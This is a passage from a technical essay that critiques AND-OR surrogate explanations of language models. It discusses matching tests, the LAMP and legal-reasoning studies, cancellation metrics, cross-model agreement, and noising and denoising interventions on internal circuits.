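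Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Simplifying one attention head that appears to help copy earlier text produced the largest gap. Agreement on repeated words was then 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap.

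These percentages are weak evidence about AND-OR surrogates, because the models were tiny and the researchers simplified the models' internal vectors instead of fitting a formula to their outputs. But the experiment shows why a simplified model needs testing on a different kind of input than it was built from. Friedman and colleagues suggest that building the simplified model from more varied data might narrow the gap, although a feature that matters mainly for unusual inputs could still get lost. The published matching tests of AND-OR surrogates use only masked copies of the original prompt.

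### LAMP's test on rewritten text

In *LAMP*, a paper presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) tested a surrogate of language models on natural rewordings. They ask the model to classify a text, state a probability, and give importance weights to five factors behind its answer. They then change these weights slightly, send them back to the model, and record the new probability each time. The surrogate is a linear formula fitted to the results. It predicts the probability from the weights and has no terms for words.

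The formula might work only for artificially altered weights, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite each text to reflect the altered weights. In one film review, "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging". They then prompted the original model for a probability and new weights for the rewritten text, and compared that probability with the one the formula predicted from the new weights.

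The experiment covered four models, all now old (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large), and three data sets (film reviews, borderline-harmful prompts and hateful comments). The table gives the range of average squared errors over the 12 combinations.

| Method | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.010 | 0.246 |
| LIME | 0.129 | 0.721 |

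LAMP's errors correspond to typical misses of about 7 to 28 percentage points. It did better than SHAP in ten combinations. LIME did worse than a constant guess of 0.5 in at least eight. (The paper gives that guess an error of 0.3646 in one case, which must be a mistake, since its squared error can't exceed 0.25.)

LIME's poor results are weak evidence against word-based surrogates in general. For each text, Chen and colleagues fitted one coefficient per word to only 50 altered copies, so a review with more than 50 distinct words has no unique fit. LAMP also had an advantage because the model supplied new weights after reading the rewritten text, so the effect of the new wording didn't have to be predicted from the formula alone.

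The comparison also lacks an important baseline, which would predict the original text's probability for every rewrite. Most rewrites were close to the originals, with average similarity scores between 0.69 and 0.92 (identical texts score 1). If the probabilities barely moved, a formula that captured none of the changes could still have a small error. LAMP's R² on the altered weights was only 0.16 to 0.42, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to regions where the probability hardly changes. A test of an AND-OR surrogate on edited text would need the same baseline.

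### How much does local accuracy promise?

Defenders of surrogates can reply to much of this criticism that a local explanation is meant to be accurate only near one input. LIME's inventors never claimed that its formula for one review would work for another, and nobody should expect "green hand" weights to apply to "novice". Ren and colleagues add that an input can look strange to a person without producing abnormal features in the network. They judge masking by whether it removes a variable's effects without adding new ones.

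This is a good defence of the surrogate's limited scope, but a less convincing one of the masked states, because many of them aren't close to the prompt. Chen and colleagues criticise LIME for a similar reason, citing earlier evidence that its masked copies are often not truly local.

The problem is worse for a surrogate with only AND terms, because its weights are computed starting from the fully masked prompt, one of the least natural states in the table. The weights of a surrogate with only OR terms are computed starting from the full prompt, so an analyst who wants a local explanation has a reason to look at the single-word OR weights first.

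### Three checks on ordinary inputs

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with a second masking method. Deletion and a neutral placeholder can both be used with a closed model. The analyst should compare the signs and sizes of the large terms, then use each surrogate to predict the other method's scores. Low R² values mean that the explanation depends on the masking method. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing explanation methods under identical perturbations, because the results of deletion tests depend on how the words are removed. Agreement between the two masking methods is reassuring, but both could distort the model's behaviour in the same way.

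The second check uses fluent deletions. Removing "with an axe" from "Andy chased Bob with an axe" leaves a normal sentence, so the surrogate should predict how the score changes. The analyst can collect a few dozen such edits, including some that remove two or three phrases, and compare the predicted changes with the real ones. Edits that would leave broken sentences need replacement words. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill the gaps, producing one fluent text for each mask. The new words can also affect the score, since changing "a green hand" to "a steady hand" adds a meaning as well as removing one. Hase and colleagues found that averaging predictions over plausible replacements often lowered accuracy by more than ten points compared with the best masking method, so fluency alone doesn't make a replacement neutral. Trying several fillings for each gap would show how much the result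 depends on them.

The last check is to refit the surrogate on paraphrases and see which terms persist. The result is easiest to interpret if only the text around the chosen words changes, because each term then has an exact counterpart. *perturber* (2026), a prompt-rewriting service, offers separate tools for changing vocabulary, register and other features. Its documentation warns that free paraphrasing is a confounded test of sensitivity because a paraphrase can also improve the model's accuracy, so the analyst should record the full-prompt score for each version. As before, repeated fits to the original prompt show how much of the variation comes from the fitting procedure alone.

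## How can a surrogate that matches the scores still mislead?

The procedure for building an AND-OR surrogate uses only a table of the network's scores. Two networks with the same table therefore get the same surrogate, even if they compute their scores differently. So a surrogate can match the scores perfectly and still mislead a reader about why the model gave its answer.

### Two networks with one surrogate

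Two networks could both give the "green hand" scores of −4, −3.5, −3 and 1 but compute them differently. In the first, a single component detects the phrase and adds 3.5 to the score. In the second, two components detect it, and either one is enough to add the 3.5. Masking words can't distinguish the networks, so both surrogates have an AND term of 3.5 on the pair. But disabling one detector lowers the first network's score on the full prompt to −2.5 and leaves the second's at 1.

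Backups like this exist in real language models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) that when either of two internal paths is enough to produce an effect, the paths usually do the same job. In the second network above, the surrogate describes the AND relationship between the words but not the OR relationship between the components.

### How lawyers labelled the phrases

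The legal study from earlier sections shows how easily a description of scores can become a claim about reasons. In a later version, *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two legal models (SaulLM-7B-Instruct and BAI-Law-13B) and two general ones (Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B). They conclude that over half of the terms represent unreasonable or incorrect justifications, even when the verdict is right.

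Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled the ten phrases in each case, and the majority decided:

- Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the verdict.
- Irrelevant phrases describe the circumstances without directly supporting the verdict.
- Forbidden phrases are sensitive but misleading, such as another person's actions.

In the case where Andy bites Charlie and Bob kills Charlie with a shovel, all 16 labellers marked "with a shovel" as forbidden for the judgment on Andy. The closest votes were 13 to 3, on "hit" and "had an argument". The labels therefore seem reliable, though the researchers deliberately chose simple cases.

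An AND term counts as reliable if it has at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. For an OR term, the researchers split the weight equally among its phrases and count the relevant phrases' portions as reliable. For example, an OR term with weight 0.3 on "bit", "slightly injured" and "death", two of which are relevant, would add 0.2 to the reliable total and 0.1 to the unreliable total. The reliable share is the reliable total divided by the sum of all absolute weights.

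In the shovel case, 58.5% of SaulLM's weight and 55.5% of BAI-Law's was unreliable, although both verdicts were correct. The paper works through eight cases with both legal models, not counting those about occupation. The unreliable share ranged from 13% to 68% across the 16 results and was above half in eight of them.

### The share expected by chance

These percentages depend partly on the scoring rule, which would count some of a model's weight as reliable even if the weights had nothing to do with the lawyers' labels. The table shows how much to expect for three kinds of term, if the weight is spread evenly within each kind.

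| Case | Relevant / irrelevant / forbidden phrases | Single phrases | AND terms on two phrases | OR terms | Reported reliable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's shovel | 4 / 2 / 4 | 40% | 31% | 40% | 41.5% (SaulLM), 44.5% (BAI-Law) |
| Andy's punch | 4 / 6 / 0 | 40% | 67% | 40% | 76.9% (SaulLM), 77.0% (BAI-Law) |
| Robbery, two versions | 3 / 7 / 0 | 30% | 53% | 30% | 81.4% and 84.0% (SaulLM) |

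In the shovel case, both models are only slightly above the chance level for single phrases. If the measure is sound, this suggests that they hardly distinguish Andy's actions from Bob's. But part of the drop from about 77% in the punch case to about 42% in the shovel case comes from the rule, which disqualifies any AND term containing a forbidden phrase. To compare cases fairly, the researchers would need to report each result alongside its chance level.

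### Cancellation between terms

Three of SaulLM's AND terms in the shovel case each cover a single phrase about Bob. "Death" has a weight of −1.04, "with a shovel" 0.93 and "injuring" 0.19. Their absolute values add 2.16 to the unreliable total. But the weights have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so together they change the score of "assault" on the full prompt by only 0.08, which can move a probability by at most two percentage points. The model responds to each phrase, but these three weights don't show that Bob's actions had much effect on the verdict.

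Chen and colleagues measure how much the kept terms offset each other:

cancellation = 1 − ( |Σ A(S)| + |Σ O(S)| ) / ( Σ |A(S)| + Σ |O(S)| )

The results, in per cent, cover five collections of legal cases:

| Collection | Qwen | DeepSeek | BAI-Law | SaulLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | 78.00 | 82.46 | 62.67 | not tested |
| LeCaRD | 78.70 | 65.58 | 85.38 | not tested |
| LEVEN | 78.40 | 77.58 | 83.72 | not tested |
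| LegalBench | 75.31 | 83.10 | not tested | 76.60 |
| LexGLUE | 98.25 | 96.18 | not tested | 29.97 |

SaulLM's figure on LexGLUE is the only one below 60%, even though the two general models had the highest figures of all on the same collection.

Cancellation can occur when a model responds sensibly to conflicting evidence, though the researchers interpret it as a sign of ambiguity in the model's judgment, and often of noise. Facts in a legal case can support opposite conclusions, and a good judge should respond to both kinds. In the film review where "superb" adds 4 and "tedious" subtracts 3.9, both responses are sensible, yet cancellation is 99%.

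The cancellation figure also depends on which terms the analyst uses to describe the scores. In the "boring and disappointing" review, AND terms alone give 67% cancellation, but a single OR term gives the same scores with none. So a search that stops before reaching the smallest penalty can leave cancellation that a better fit would remove. The formula can also miss cancellation between AND and OR terms because it totals their weights separately. If the AND terms add 2 and the OR terms subtract 2, the formula returns zero.

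### From a weight to a reason

The weight of −1.04 on "death" may reflect a reasonable reading of an incomplete text, even though it seems to show that SaulLM attributes Bob's actions to Andy. A single-phrase AND weight comes from a comparison in which the other nine phrases are masked. The remaining text says that Andy and Bob deceived Charlie, that each did something unspecified to Charlie, and that Charlie died. From this text alone, a careful lawyer might also think Andy was likely to face a charge more serious than assault. To find out how "death" affects the judgment when Andy's actions are visible, an analyst would mask only that phrase in the full prompt.

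Most of the weight was on terms with few phrases. The researchers also take this as evidence that the models guess from local patterns, and as a challenge to the idea that they reason in long chains. But the number of phrases in a term (its order) doesn't show how many steps the model takes to process them. For example, a model that has memorized 7 × 8 and one that adds up eight sevens could have the same two-variable term.

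The paper's best evidence of a fault comes from editing the input, which doesn't require a surrogate. In the robbery case, the victim is a judge walking home from work, and SaulLM outputs "Robbery". The output stays the same when the researchers change the victim's occupation to "a lawyer" or "a policeman", but becomes "Not mentioned" when they change it to "a volunteer" or "a programmer". The output therefore depends on the victim's occupation, which should make no difference.

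The reliable share was above 80% for both the judge and the volunteer, so checking it would not have revealed this. The researchers link the changed verdict to terms that include the occupation. One of them, an AND term on the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the occupation changed from judge to volunteer. The scoring rule counts this term as reliable because "belongings" is relevant and none of the phrases is forbidden.

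### Another language model as the surrogate

Researchers who can't see inside a commercial model sometimes study an open one instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families to test whether this is justified. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. For every pair of models, they measured prediction agreement as the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds of "yes" against "no". They then removed one sentence at a time and measured attribution agreement as the squared correlation between the resulting changes in log-odds.

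Median agreement between models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered attribution agreement to 0.168. Models that give similar answers can therefore respond differently to the same deletion.

Part of the gap comes from pooling questions with different answers. Two models that both separate "yes" questions from "no" questions will have strongly correlated scores even if they agree on little else. The gap shrinks or reverses when the comparison covers only one correct answer at a time:

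| Questions compared | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "yes", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "no", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

So we can't conclude that models always agree more on answers than on what drives them. But attribution agreement was at most moderate in all of these groups, and repeated runs showed that it could have reached at least 0.913 despite random variation in the outputs.

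An AND-OR surrogate is less prone to this problem because it is fitted to the scores of masked prompts, and the effect of removing a word is the difference between two of those scores. If the surrogate is within 0.2 of the model on both scores, its estimate of the effect is off by at most 0.4. That error matters little for an effect of 3, but it could turn an effect of 0.3 into −0.1, reversing its direction.

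Chlenski and colleagues also measured how much attention each open model gave to each part of the prompt. These attention patterns were very similar across models, with a median agreement of 0.904, but they predicted almost nothing about the effects of deletions (0.002). Similarity between two models' internals can therefore be as misleading as similarity between their outputs.

### Rival surrogates of the same choices

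Another way to test an explanation is to fit several surrogates to the same behaviour and see whether they give the same reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models to choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They fitted three formulas to the choices:

- The first gives each attribute a fixed weight per step of difference.
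- The second allows a two-step difference to count for more or less than twice a one-step difference.
- The third estimates a separate probability for every combination of differences, and leans on the second formula where data are scarce.

All three formulas predicted between 80.4% and 80.6% of the models' choices on new problems, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one. Freedman and Toni then compared each formula's main driver, the attribute that most favoured the predicted option. Any two formulas had the same main driver in 92.5% to 95.8% of cases.

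This mild disagreement counts against the idea that equally accurate surrogates usually give different explanations. However, the three formulas are closely related. AND and OR descriptions of the same scores can differ more. For example, the "green hand" surrogate matches the scores equally well with or without a term for "green".

The language models' own explanations differed more from the first formula. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the formula's driver only 61% of the time. Some of these mismatches were near-ties, but in 314 of them the researchers removed each of the two attributes' ratings from the prompt separately. Removing the formula's driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0%. A surrogate can therefore be a better guide to a model's behaviour than the model's own account. The test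 shows which information affects the choice, but not how the model processes it.

Agreement between surrogates is also less reassuring when one interested party chose them all, because that party can pick high-fidelity surrogates that hide the model's real criteria.

### Rudin's objection and Páez's defence

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere. If it were right everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin adds that an explanation can make nearly the same predictions as a model while using completely different features. For decisions with serious consequences, Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly.

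AND-OR surrogates illustrate the dilemma. The complete surrogate is exact but too long to read, and pruning it until it is readable usually introduces errors. A readable surrogate can sometimes be exact, because a complex network can behave simply on a limited set of inputs. For example, if any one of ten phrases is enough to trigger the same response, a single OR term reproduces all 1,024 scores exactly. Even then, the surrogate could fail on other text, and Rudin's point about features would still apply to the network's internal computation.

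In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argues that a simplified model of an AI system can help people understand it, just as scientists learn from idealised models that are not literally true. How closely the model must follow the original system depends on who is using it and for what.

The ideal gas law shows the strength and limits of this defence. It falsely treats gas molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it predicts pressure well in ordinary conditions. Engineers can rely on it because they know it becomes inaccurate at high pressure. A list of ten terms can help in the same way if it comes with its errors and the range of inputs it was tested on. An editor can then use the list to decide which phrase to cut without believing that the network adds up ten weights. But a defendant who wants to know whether a model confused two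 people needs a true account of what happened, not just a useful simplification.

### Terms that recur across inputs

Researchers who favour the method don't rely on matching alone. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* concedes that matching is "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness and looks for terms that several models share. Li and Zhang looked for terms that recur across inputs, reasoning that a mathematical artefact probably wouldn't recur.

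One test used a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes. The AND term for the light, front wheel and middle frame had a positive weight in each of five different motorbikes. In another test, a network learned to judge finished games of tic-tac-toe. Its terms included three marks across the middle row and three down the right-hand column, which are both winning lines.

The tic-tac-toe terms are not artefacts, since they correspond to the rules of the game. But for the same reason, they reveal little about how the network works. Any network that classifies the games correctly has to respond to a complete line, whether it checks the eight winning lines one by one or uses some other method. Recurring terms show that the network has learned a regularity in the task.

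This kind of test is also harder to apply to language because two prompts may have no words in common, whereas the middle square means the same thing in every game and every motorbike has a front wheel. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of similar sentences.

### Terms that recur across models

When surrogates were fitted separately to the two BERT models, they shared 16 of their 50 largest terms on an example sentence, well above the one or two expected by chance.

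Lou and colleagues made a much broader comparison, with 15 open models and texts from finance and Wikipedia. They count a term as shared by two models if both surrogates keep it and give its weight the same sign. The number of shared terms ranged from 2 to 22, and unshared terms from 58 to 78, which suggests that each surrogate kept about 80 terms. Two random selections of 80 from the 2,046 possible terms would have about three in common, and about half of those would agree in sign. The lowest count is therefore close to chance, while the highest is far above it.

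Shared terms were stronger on average and involved fewer words. To measure their contribution to the score, the researchers used

κ = |shared total| / ( |shared total| + |unshared total| )

where each total adds up the weights with their signs. Between the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, κ was 61% to 77%. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that advanced models may be converging on common patterns of inference.

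κ can be high even when most of the weight is unshared, because unshared terms can cancel. Suppose the shared terms have positive weights that total 2, and the unshared terms add 5 and subtract 4.5. Then κ is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%, although the shared terms have only 17% of the absolute weight. The unshared terms nearly cancel on the full prompt, but they may not once a few words are masked. Lou and colleagues think such terms behave like noise. They may be right, but a small net total doesn't establish it.

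The choice of output also favoured agreement. For each prompt, the researchers explained the token with the best combined ranking in the two models, so they compared the models on a word that both rated as likely. Models trained on similar text should use some of the same clues to predict such a word. Shared terms are good evidence that the models rely on the same words, but the models may process those words differently.

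### What only interventions inside the model can test

To learn how a network produces a joint effect, researchers have to change something inside the network, between the prompt and the score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues combine two ways of doing this. Both begin by recording the network's activations (internal values) on a normal prompt and on an altered version of it.

Noising runs the normal prompt but replaces some activations with those from the altered prompt. If two paths are both necessary, replacing either one disrupts the output. If either path is enough, replacing one has little effect because the other still works, so noising can miss backup paths. Denoising runs the altered prompt and restores some normal activations. It reveals backup paths, because restoring one is enough to bring back the effect, but it can miss paths that work only together.

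Comparing the noising and denoising results sorts the connections into three groups. Connections found only by noising form AND relationships, those found only by denoising form OR relationships, and those found by both make separate contributions that add up. The researchers checked this on GPT-2 small, an old model, by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two in AND relationships, but very little damage in OR relationships.

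An analyst could use the same approach to investigate the "green hand" term by masking "green" in the altered prompt and looking for components whose replacement removes the joint effect of 3.5 but leaves the separate effects of 0.5 and 1. If a few components pass this test, the term corresponds to an identifiable part of the network. If the effect is spread across hundreds of components that also have other functions, the term still summarizes the scores correctly but doesn't correspond to a distinct part of the computation.

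Internal methods can mislead in the same way as surrogates if researchers judge them only by how well they match the output. Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, often define faithfulness as how closely the circuit's output matches the whole model's. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that meets this standard needs only one connection from each OR relationship, so it can reproduce the output while leaving out every backup connection.
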